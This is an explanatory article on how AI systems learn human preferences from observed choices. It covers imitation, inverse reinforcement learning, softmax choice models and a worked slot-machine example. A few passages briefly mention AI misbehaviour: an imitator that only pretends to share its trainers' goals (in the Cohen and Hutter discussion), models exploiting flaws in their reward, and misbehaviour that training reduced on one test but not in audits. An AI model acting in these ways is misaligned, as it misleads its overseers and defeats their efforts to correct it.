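# How AI systems can learn preferences by watching people whose values differ

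## Learning from another agent's choices

Learning preferences by observation means inferring what someone wants from their choices. Economists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers all study this problem. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a social network that picks posts and advertisements based on a user's past behaviour. In a larger example, researchers used 110 million recorded Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, believe this is the largest published application of the method the researchers used. The one who watches is called the observer and the one being watched is called the observed agent, and either can be a person or a machine.

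The observer sees which option the agent takes, but not why or what the agent got out of it. In *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review of how people learn from one another, Morishita and Suzuki (2026) distinguish learning from other people's rewards, which psychologists call emulation, from learning from their actions. The distinction matters because an observer that sees a snack drop out of a vending machine can judge it by its own taste and ignore the buyer's, while one that sees only which button the buyer pressed has to reason about the buyer to learn anything about the snack.

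A choice depends on what the options yield, what the agent believes they yield, how much it wants each result, and how consistently it acts on those wants. The observer sees only the choice, so to infer one of these causes it has to assume something about the others, and a false assumption about one leads to a false conclusion about another. One easy mistake is to assume that the agent wants what the observer wants. Someone who dislikes chocolate gains little by copying a chocolate lover, but may learn a lot from that person's choices once they know the person loves chocolate.

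### A slot-machine example

The following example and its numbers are invented. Its layout resembles that of an experiment in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), in which people watched others play slot machines that paid out food.

Three machines, A, B and C, each pay out one item of food per play, with fixed probabilities. A person who has played long enough to know the odds keeps choosing among all three. This person values chocolate at 1, crisps at 0.5 and nuts at 0. The observer has the opposite taste and values chocolate at 0, crisps at 0.5 and nuts at 1.

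| Machine | Chocolate | Crisps | Nuts | Worth to the person | Worth to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last two columns are averages. For example, machine A is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8 to the person and 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 to the observer. The person and the observer agree about B but disagree completely about which of the other machines is best. Real differences in values are usually milder, but an extreme case makes the errors easy to see.

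The person's scores for the foods form a reward function, which represents an agent's preferences by giving a number to each state of affairs, or to each action in each state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (Rawat and Rust point out that economists use "policy" for things like tax rates, which causes confusion between the fields.) With enough plays, the observer can work out the person's policy directly from the record, but it never sees the reward function.

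The slot machines present the same situation on every play, so there is nothing to plan. In most tasks of practical interest, actions affect the situations that follow, as when a driver's turn at one junction changes which roads come next. Researchers describe such tasks as Markov decision processes, which add a rule for how actions change the situation and a discount on later rewards to the reward function. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected to follow.

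### How values turn into choices

A perfect chooser would play A every time. Real people vary, and an observer needs a rule that allows for it. The usual one is the softmax choice model, in which the probability of choosing option *a* is

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b)),

where V(a) is the option's value to the chooser, the sum runs over all the options *b* on offer, and β (beta) sets how closely choice follows value. With beta at 5, the three machines get weights of exp(4) = 54.6, exp(2.5) = 12.2 and exp(1.25) = 3.5. Dividing each by their total of 70.3 gives the person's policy: A about 78% of the time, B 17% and C 5%. At a beta of 0 the person would play each machine a third of the time. At 1 the shares would be 43%, 32% and 25%, and at 20 the person would play A on more than 99% of turns.

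The same formula is also called Boltzmann rationality or multinomial logit. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The standard method for training chatbots on human feedback also relies on it. People compare pairs of answers, and a model uses how often they pick one answer over the other to estimate how much better it is.

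Pitis restates an argument for the exponential form that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. It assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer, and that the better option is always more likely to be chosen. The odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, must equal the odds of A over C. Since the differences add while the odds multiply, the function from differences to odds must turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. Here the differences of 0.3 and 0.25 give odds of 4.48 and 3.49, so the odds of A over C are their product, about 15.6.

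The weak point is the premise "whatever else is on offer", which Pitis grants fails when options resemble one another. If a fourth machine with exactly the same contents as A were added, one would expect the person to split their usual A plays between the two. The softmax model instead predicts that the two identical machines will together take 87% of plays and that B's share will fall from 17% to 10%, even though the person's tastes haven't changed.

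The randomness can also be explained in more than one way. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, but the answer matters for anyone who wants to help the person. In the account that economists took from Daniel McFadden, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent always picks what is best for it at that moment, but the observer cannot see part of its reward. If that part follows a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the choices look like softmax to the observer. In the other account, the agent makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. For the 5% of turns on which the person plays C, McFadden's account implies that something about C appealed to them at the time and a helper should respect the choice, while the error account implies that they slipped and a helper should have steered them to A.

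The choices also do not reveal beta by itself, because doubling every value and halving beta leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An observer that does not know beta therefore cannot tell a careful chooser with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

### Copying, inferring rewards, inferring minds

The simplest thing an observer can do is imitate the agent, which means learning its policy and following it. Other names for this technique include behavioural cloning and learning from demonstration. Rawat and Rust class it as supervised learning, which here means collecting pairs of situations and actions and fitting a rule that predicts the action from the situation. The observer need not assume that the agent chooses well, or even that it wants anything. In the example, an imitator ends up playing A on 78% of its turns without learning anything about chocolate.

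In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, and a machine finds by trial and error a policy that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer treats the workings of the world as known, assumes a rule for how the agent chooses, and looks for rewards that would make the observed choices likely. A designer can then train a new policy on the recovered rewards, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, and that policy can cover situations the agent never faced. However, the observer has to assume that the agent chooses nearly as well as it could. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe a film recommender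 whose user is still finding out which films they like. The user tries several genres before settling on thrillers, and an observer that took every early choice at face value would wrongly infer that the user likes the genres they were only trying out.

Preference inference drops that assumption. The observer estimates what the agent wants together with the agent's beliefs and habitual errors. The softmax model already allows for random error, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that random noise cannot account for all the ways people choose badly. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what this person values. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) apply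 the idea to observing AI systems. They warn that an observer who assumes perfect maximisation risks attributing a language model's reasoning errors to its preferences.

The added freedom makes it harder to tell beliefs from preferences, as the slot machines show. Suppose the record showed the reverse order, with 78% of plays on C, 17% on B and 5% on A. The person might love chocolate and have mixed up A and C. Or they might love nuts, share the observer's scores and know the machines perfectly well, in which case the softmax model predicts 74%, 21% and 5%. Starting from even odds, an observer would need roughly 600 plays, on average, to favour the true explanation by 20 to 1. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, found the same difficulty in simulations. At realistic sample sizes, choices under uncertainty gave little information about beliefs and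 utilities separately, because a change in one could offset a change in the other.

### Two meanings of "inverse RL"

The term "inverse RL" refers to different problems in AI and neuroscience. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual problem in AI, where the observer knows the transition function (the rule for how actions change the situation) but not the reward function. Collette and colleagues gave their participants the opposite task, in which they already knew which foods the other players liked and had to infer from those players' choices what the machines contained.

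Collette and colleagues took the framework from AI and describe what they found as "a variation of inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL). The problem in their experiment is easy to confuse with IRL because "reward" has a different meaning in each. In AI it means the score the agent attaches to a result, while in the experiment it means what comes out of the machine. Below, we use IRL in its AI sense and call the problem of inferring what the machine gives "outcome inference".

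Economists have used a method closely related to outcome inference. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, the researchers could take the server's reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so they could infer from the directions of the serves what each server believed about their chances. Outcome inference goes further and uses the agent's beliefs to infer what is true, so its conclusions are only as reliable as the agent's knowledge.

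| Method | What the observer takes as known | What it can conclude when the person mostly plays A |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Nothing beyond the choices | Play A most of the time |
| IRL | The machines' contents and the choice rule | The person likes chocolate best |
| Preference inference | The machines' contents and a range of possible beliefs and errors | The person probably likes chocolate best, unless they have mixed up the machines |
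| Outcome inference | The person's tastes and the choice rule | A probably pays out the most chocolate |

### An observer with its own goal, and an assistant

The effect of a difference in values depends on the observer's purpose. The observer may be pursuing a goal of its own, like the Adélie penguins that Morishita and Suzuki describe, which wait until the first bird has entered the water and follow if no predator appears. This works because all the penguins want to avoid being eaten. The observer at the slot machines has different values from the person it watches. If it copies the person's favourite and plays A, it gets an average of 0.2 per play, when C would have brought it 0.75. It bears this loss itself because it acted on the person's values as though they were its own.

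An assistant watches a person in order to serve them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that learns from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee. The robot should act on that, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The paper proposes an assistance game, in which the robot receives the same reward as the human but doesn't know at first what that reward is. An assistant choosing a machine for the person should pick A, even though A is the worst of the three by the assistant's own scores. Copying the person would work fairly well here. If the assistant played each machine as often as the person does, the person would get about 0.72 per play, against a best possible 0.8. The danger is that the assistant will assume the person shares its tastes. It would then choose C, and the person would get 0.25.

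The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to detect. An observer that wanted nuts and keeps receiving chocolate can notice and change machines. An assistant that keeps handing the person nuts scores 0.75 by its own measure, so it can detect its mistake only by watching the person's reaction.

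## Imitation and its failure when goals differ

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to recorded pairs (s, a) of situations and actions. The policy, usually a neural network, has adjustable parameters θ, and the observer tunes them to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. To do so, it minimises the average over all pairs of

−log π(a | s; θ),

where π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s.

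Every play at the slot machines happens in the same situation, so the policy is just three probabilities, one for each machine. Choosing each machine with probability one third gives an average loss of 1.10. Matching the person's frequencies of 78%, 17% and 5% gives the lowest possible loss, 0.65. The loss formula has no term for what the machines give out, so the observer's taste for nuts doesn't affect the result.

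### Drift into unfamiliar situations

A policy that copies a human almost perfectly in the recorded situations can still fail once its own actions determine which situations come next. A driving policy that steers slightly wide ends up closer to the edge of the road than the human driver ever was. It has few training examples from that position, so it steers worse and drifts further. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift. Dean Pomerleau encountered the problem in the 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive a van from human driving. The drivers never strayed far from the road, so the training data didn't show how to get back to it.

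In the worst case, the imitator never recovers from an error, so an early error spoils every later step. If it errs with probability ε at each of T steps, the expected number of spoiled steps can approach εT²/2. A 1% error rate spoils about half a step on average in a ten-step task, and 37 steps in a hundred-step task. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the same quadratic bound to AI agents that use websites. Collecting more recordings may not be enough to prevent this. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning errors grew strongly with task length in its simulations, and suggests that this is more likely because the imitator cannot represent the expert's rule than because it has seen too few examples.

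The best-known remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right actions, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes variants that need less expert input, in which the robot asks for help only when a situation looks new or risky, or a human takes over when the robot struggles. Many robots also commit to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that cloning errors can grow exponentially with task length, and that predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier states reduces this growth.

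Cloning can also fail when demonstrators do the same job in different ways. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise its average squared error may steer down the middle and hit it. Gao and colleagues report that, on a robot insertion task with a one-millimetre tolerance, such a policy succeeded 6.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a policy that could represent several distinct strategies.

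These remedies all make the copy more faithful to the demonstrator, which helps only if the demonstrator's behaviour is worth copying.

### Copying someone with opposite tastes

The nut-loving observer that plays each machine as often as the person does earns 0.78 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.28 per play. Choosing at random would earn it 0.48, and always playing C would earn it 0.75. The better the person is at getting chocolate, the less the observer earns by copying them. Copying a person who chose carelessly, with a beta of 1, would earn it 0.43, compared with 0.20 at a beta of 20.

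An observer that knows its tastes are the opposite of the person's could reverse the person's ranking of the machines and play the one the person plays least. Each play gives exactly one food, and the observer's score for each food is 1 minus the person's. Each machine's value to the observer is therefore 1 minus its value to the person, so the reversed ranking is correct and the observer picks C.

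Inversion can also fail. Consider an observer who values crisps at 1 and the other foods at 0. Machines A, B and C are worth 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 to this observer, so B is best. Inversion still picks C and earns 0.3, which is less than the 0.37 from choosing at random. This can happen because, with three foods, two people's rankings of the machines can differ without being opposites. If there were only two foods, any two people who aren't indifferent would rank the machines either identically or in reverse, so either copying or inverting would work.

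Inverting a person's ranking can fail even when the observer's tastes are the exact opposite of theirs. Suppose someone installs a fourth machine that pays out nothing. The person plays it least, so an observer that inverts the ranking will choose it and get nothing. People avoid some options because of their particular tastes and others because the options are bad for everyone, and a ranking of choices doesn't distinguish between the two.

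### Biasing the choice or changing the value

People seldom rely on copying alone, because they also see the results of their own choices. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared several accounts of how people combine the two. In each of them, the learner keeps an estimate Q of what each option is worth. After choosing option c and receiving reward r, it updates

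Q(c) ← Q(c) + α_p [r − Q(c)],

where α_p is the learning rate for its own experience. A softmax rule turns the estimates into choice probabilities.

In decision biasing, watching a demonstrator choose option d shifts the learner's next choice and leaves its estimates alone:

π(d) ← π(d) + α_i [1 − π(d)],

where α_i sets the strength of imitation. In value shaping, the learner treats the demonstrator's choice as if it had itself received a reward of 1, which is why Najar and colleagues call it a pseudo-reward:

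Q(d) ← Q(d) + α_i [1 − Q(d)].

The difference matters a good deal to the nut lover. Suppose it already knows what the machines are worth to it and chooses with a beta of 5. It then plays A on 5% of turns and earns 0.67 on average. With α_i at 0.1, decision biasing raises the chance of A to 14% after the person plays it and lowers the expected payoff to 0.62, but only for the next play. Under value shaping, each play of A that the nut lover observes raises its estimate of A. Twelve in a row raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.77, so it now rates A above C, the best machine, which it values at 0.75. The estimate will come back down only when the nut lover plays A itself and gets less than it expected.

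Najar and colleagues tested these accounts, along with one in which the learner infers the demonstrator's preferences and leans towards them. Participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols that won or lost them a point. The better symbol won 70% of the time in an experiment with 24 people and 60% of the time in one with 44. Between turns, they saw what they believed were another participant's choices, but not the results. A computer generated these choices. A skilled demonstrator picked the better symbol 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20%. The smaller group saw both kinds of demonstrator, while each person in the larger group saw only one.

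Value shaping best fitted the choices of people who watched a skilled demonstrator, partly because a demonstration's influence lasted beyond the learner's next choice. The decision-biasing models could not reproduce this lasting influence. Value shaping also fitted best in data from another 302 people, who faced odds that drifted over time and watched recordings of real players. In all three experiments, people learned more from their own results than from demonstrations.

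With an unskilled demonstrator, a model that left out the demonstrations fitted best, but people did not ignore them entirely. In the experiment with 44 participants, those watching a skilled demonstrator chose correctly 5 percentage points more often than when learning alone, and those watching an unskilled one 4 points less often. The second group could have done much better by choosing the symbol the demonstrator rejected, which was correct 80% of the time. Some may have done so, since value shaping fitted this group better than the model without demonstrations when Najar and colleagues allowed the imitation rate to go negative.

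Participants never saw the demonstrator's results, so they needed some other way to judge skill. Najar and colleagues propose that they used agreement:

α_i ← α_i + α_m [τ − α_i],

where τ is 1 if the demonstrator picks the option the learner currently rates highest and 0 otherwise, and α_m sets how fast trust changes. This rule explained choices in the first two experiments better than a fixed imitation rate did. Among the 302, where the gap in skill was smaller, people copied the better player more only if they had also seen the players' scores on an intelligence test.

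The experimenters had told participants that each symbol was worth the same to both players, so disagreement was a fair sign of incompetence. When tastes differ, disagreement may reflect only that difference. The rule would still protect a nut lover who knows the machines, because the person agrees with it on just 5% of plays and its trust in the person would settle near that level. The rule would not protect a newcomer. If the newcomer rates all the machines equally, the rule counts any choice the person makes as agreement. Value shaping then makes the chosen machine the newcomer's favourite, so the person's next play of that machine also counts as agreement. Witt and colleagues have since run an experiment in which players' rewards differ.

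### What the copier takes on

Value shaping leaves open whether people come to like what others choose. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, tested this on 359 people who gambled in groups of three. Everyone saw the payoffs of both options and the others' choices, which carried no information about which option would pay. In the first of the two studies, people were still more likely to stay with a losing option if all three had picked it. If agreement were rewarding in the way money is, background colours that appeared with it should have become more attractive. Participants did come to find colours that appeared with winnings more pleasant, but not colours that appeared with agreement. A model that tracked copying separately from money fitted better than one that counted agreement as a reward. The term "pseudo-reward" may therefore describe the mathematics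 of imitation better than people's experience of it. Najar and colleagues accept that their one-step task cannot distinguish an added reward from a lasting change in the policy. A 2023 review, *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making*, calls for more evidence on decision biasing and value shaping.

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes a deeper kind of copying, "imitative incentive learning", in which one agent adopts another's incentives. Rigoli suggests this may have evolved partly because it helps people cooperate. A nut lover who learned this way would come to want chocolate and be happy with A, but only because its own values had changed.

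Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, used simulations to test how the two forms of imitation hold up when the demonstrator leaves or the rewards change. Artificial learners searched a grid for rewards, first alongside an expert for ten rounds and then alone for ten. Value-shaping learners matched the expert and kept up their performance after it left. Among decision-biasing learners, the performance of those without a map of the grid collapsed, falling below that of similar learners that had never seen an expert. Those that had built a map kept improving and eventually overtook the value-shaping learners. When the experimenters swapped two rewards, the values taken from the expert could mislead, and performance dropped at first in nearly every group. The learners with maps recovered because they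 could plan new routes.

### When the demonstrator knows more

Copying can fail even when both parties want the same thing. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns to pick fruit by watching human pickers. People judge ripeness partly by touch. The robot has no sense of touch, so it should inspect doubtful fruit from all sides, but the pickers never demonstrate this because they don't need to. An "imitation gap" arises when the demonstrator can perceive something the imitator cannot.

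The main example has two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The expert knows where the gold is and always opens that door. The imitator doesn't know, and sees only that experts open each door about half the time. If it does the same, it averages −45. It could have listened for the tiger first, which would have reduced its reward by 1, and ended up with 9 (ignoring the discount on later rewards and assuming it always hears correctly). But it can't learn to listen by imitating experts, however many recordings it sees, because they never do it.

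Vuorio and colleagues propose a three-stage remedy. First, the agent uses Bayesian IRL to estimate which rewards explain the expert's actions, allowing for the hidden fact the expert knew. The designer then supplies a prior belief about the penalty for exploratory actions that the expert never took, such as listening. Finally, the agent computes the best policy given its uncertainty about the rewards and the hidden fact. In a larger maze with the same doors, an agent without the designer's prior picked its first door at random, while one with a well-chosen prior did about as well as an agent trained on a hand-written reward.

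The agent's behavior depends heavily on that prior. If the prior assigns too large a penalty to exploring, the agent goes back to guessing, and if it makes exploring look as rewarding as reaching the goal, the agent keeps exploring forever. The designer also has to know in advance which exploratory actions are safe. In the experiments, the agent was given the correct method for inferring the hidden fact. The approach assumes that the agent should pursue the expert's reward, so it only addresses differences in knowledge, not values.

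### The case for imitation

Imitation doesn't require a theory of the person being copied, so it cannot misread their motives. If the person and the imitator also share goals, knowledge and abilities, such a theory may add little. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a study of the imitation gap in driving, includes an experiment in a maze. Cloning quickly reached the best possible score when the expert and imitator saw the same things, but fell short when the expert saw more.

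Imitation can also help people who have evidence of their own. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw both accumulating data and one another's opinions. Those who imitated benefited from it, even though an ideal Bayesian reasoner would not imitate at all. Imitation helps only in moderation, because a group whose members all just copied one another would not use the data.

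There is also a safety argument for imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including the argument that it might only pretend to share its trainers' goals. They conclude that extinction from this kind of system is unlikely. Their conclusion covers only extinction, and an imitator that doesn't cause it could still serve someone badly.

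The demonstrator's skill limits what imitation can achieve, although an assistant can outperform the demonstrator by avoiding their random slips. An assistant that always plays the chocolate lover's most frequent choice gets them 0.80 per play, compared with the 0.72 they get themselves. But it would copy a consistent mistake. If the person had mixed up A and C, the assistant would bring them nuts. Developers try to get past this limit by adding rewards or, for the Minecraft assistant AssistanceZero, an assistance game. Gao and colleagues describe a robot system that started from 20 to 30 demonstrations and then learned from rewards and human corrections. It succeeded every time, while the imitation baseline succeeded 49.7% of the time.

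### Imitation in current AI training

Language models learn by imitation in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes its close relation to behavioural cloning. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the training minimises the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning also has the same weaknesses, including compounding errors and dependence on the quality of the demonstrations. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) found that most language agents, which use tools and websites to carry out tasks, learned this way. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly use ones written by stronger models, as *Deep Research* (2025) describes. The model being trained then imitates another AI system, and may pick up that system's mistakes and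 preferences along with its skills.

Imitation now usually comes before reinforcement learning instead of replacing it. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to this kind of training, Verma (2026) uses fine-tuning to teach form and rewards that a program can check to teach judgement. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices, has a further training stage between the two. The student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model shows at each point what it would have written next. Like DAgger, this gives the student guidance in the situations its own behaviour leads to.

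The imitative stage also constrains later training. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) state in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models learn from rewards under a penalty for straying from a "base policy" that only predicts. The penalty is meant to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward, but they find that it can fail when the base policy is itself a learned prediction of trusted behaviour.

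Developers also use demonstrations to teach models values, with mixed results. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) reported that some of the company's training reduced misbehaviour on one test but not on separate audits, and that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient. Teaching its model Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them on identical demonstrations. The models could learn different values because the demonstrations fit more than one explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour.

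## Inferring a reward function with inverse reinforcement learning

An observer using IRL infers a person's reward function before deciding how to act, so it has to decide which explanation of the person's behaviour is right, which an imitator never has to do. This keeps the person's values separate from the observer's own. An observer that loves nuts can learn that the person at the slot machines loves chocolate and still play C.

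The observer uses its assumed model of how people choose to calculate how probable the observed choices would be under each candidate reward function. It then raises its belief in the candidates that make those choices more probable, lowers its belief in the others, and plans using the updated beliefs.

Suppose the observer at the slot machines knows what each machine contains and that the person follows the softmax model with a beta of 5. It considers two possibilities, that the person has the chocolate lover's tastes or the nut lover's, and initially treats them as equally likely.

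| Machine played | Chance if the person loves chocolate | Chance if the person loves nuts | Belief in chocolate after one such play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 5% | 94% |
| B | 17% | 21% | 45% |
| C | 5% | 74% | 6% |

A chocolate lover plays A about 16 times as often as a nut lover, so if the odds start even, one play of A makes them about 16 to 1 that the player loves chocolate, a probability of 94%. A second play of A raises that to 99.6%. A play of B is very weak evidence, because both kinds of people play it about equally often.

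The observer's conclusion depends on which candidate tastes it considers. Suppose it also allowed for someone who values only crisps and would play A 10% of the time. One play of A would then raise the probability it assigns to chocolate from 33% to 84%. If the person's real taste is not among the candidates, the observer cannot find it, however long it watches.

### How the method developed

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* began with the simplest case, in which the person never errs and the observer knows their whole policy. Call the person's action in each state a₁. A list R of rewards, one for each state, explains the behaviour if, for every other action a,

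(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here P_a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each state under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who keeps acting as the person does. The condition therefore requires the person's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Songhwai Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from the standard test for an optimal policy.

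A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward that made the person's action beat the next best by the widest margin. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this approach requires a good estimate of the policy even in states the person rarely visits, and that in some problems two actions always tie, so there is no margin to widen.

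Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as an expert without settling which reward is the true one. They remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as whether the car has just hit something, so that R(s) = w·φ(s). The value of a policy is then w·μ(π), where

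μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

is the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to collect. Two policies with the same totals are worth the same whatever the weights are. At the slot machines, the features are the foods. The person gets chocolate on 58% of plays, crisps on 27% and nuts on 14%, and an assistant that obtained the same mix would do exactly as well for them as they do themselves, even if it had no idea which food they liked.

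To match the totals, the observer starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the most. It finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to a collection, and looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection. When the largest margin it can find falls below a small number ε, it stops and mixes the policies so that their totals match the expert's. The mixture performs within ε of the expert, provided the features capture everything the expert cares about.

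Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability for every candidate reward:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) · Πᵢ exp(α Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Zᵢ.

P(R) is the observer's prior belief about the reward, α has the same role as beta, and Q* is the value of taking an action and then acting as well as possible. Zᵢ makes the probabilities of the available actions sum to 1. The slot-machine calculation is this formula with one state and two candidate rewards. The prior can include background knowledge, for instance that most states have no particular reward. Ng and Russell's method is the special case that uses such a prior and returns only the most probable reward.

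Ramachandran and Amir plan with the average reward instead. After one play of A, the observer's average scores are 0.94 for chocolate, 0.5 for crisps and 0.06 for nuts, which makes A worth 0.77, B 0.50 and C 0.28. They prove that the best policy for the average reward also has the smallest expected loss. This holds because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards.

Matching an expert's feature totals leaves another gap, since many different patterns of behaviour can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the pattern with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond those the totals require. When actions have certain results, the probability of a path ζ is

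P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where f_ζ is the path's feature totals and θ the weights. The observer fits the weights by comparing the totals it observed with those the model expects. If real drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns goes down.

This is the softmax model applied to whole paths instead of single actions, and the two versions can predict different behavior. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each route a third of the traffic. A model that applies softmax at each junction gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others.

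Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips that the model had not seen, its predicted route covered 79% of the distance the driver took. The fastest route covered 72%, and the best competing IRL method covered 78%, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from inferring preferences rather than from their particular method. The model used one set of weights for all the drivers, so it couldn't capture how their preferences differed.

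### What developers use now

Neural networks have largely replaced the linear features of these early methods. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, describe the usual modern form as a game. One network searches for the reward that best separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner trains to score well on it. This repeats until the two behaviours are hard to tell apart. The process is essentially Abbeel and Ng's loop. It takes a lot of computation because every round includes a reinforcement learning problem, and it can be unstable. Jain and colleagues nevertheless say IRL is more robust than cloning when demonstrations are scarce, and cite its use in autonomous driving.

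Their own method estimates the feature totals of the learner and the expert and trains the learner to close the gap, without using a game. From a single demonstration, with no record of which actions the expert took, it scored 16% higher than its competitors on average across simulated control tasks. The reward it uses during training is only the current gap between learner and expert, so the observer doesn't end up with a description of what the expert wants. PsiPhi-learning uses the same kind of totals to learn from agents with different goals.

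Maximum entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) remain common when the goal is to describe the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe training chatbots on human feedback as similar in spirit to IRL.

### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how rational a person is, an observer cannot determine the person's reward function. If a perfectly rational person always chooses option A, the observer learns only that no other option is better. Any rewards that rank A first fit this behavior, and so do the same rewards multiplied by ten. Rewards of zero for every option also fit, because someone indifferent to the outcome might always choose A.

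A softmax chooser reveals more, because how often they pick a worse option depends on how much worse it is. With beta known to be 5, the ratio of A plays to B plays gives the difference in value between the two machines as ln(78/17)/5, or about 0.3. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change the predicted ratio, so the rescaled scores would no longer fit the choices, but adding the same constant to every food's score would leave the predictions unchanged.

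Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar contrast when the person is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person's average losses shrink towards zero, it can learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the scores. If the person settles into softmax choice with a known beta, the observer can recover the scores once it fixes their sum.

More ambiguity appears when actions have later consequences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward that fits a given softmax policy π:

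f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here λ is 1 divided by beta, T gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy fixes only n(k − 1) of these numbers. The other n are the values of v. The slot machines have one state, so only the constant is left over. In larger problems, the observer cannot tell whether someone takes an action for its own sake or for what it leads to.

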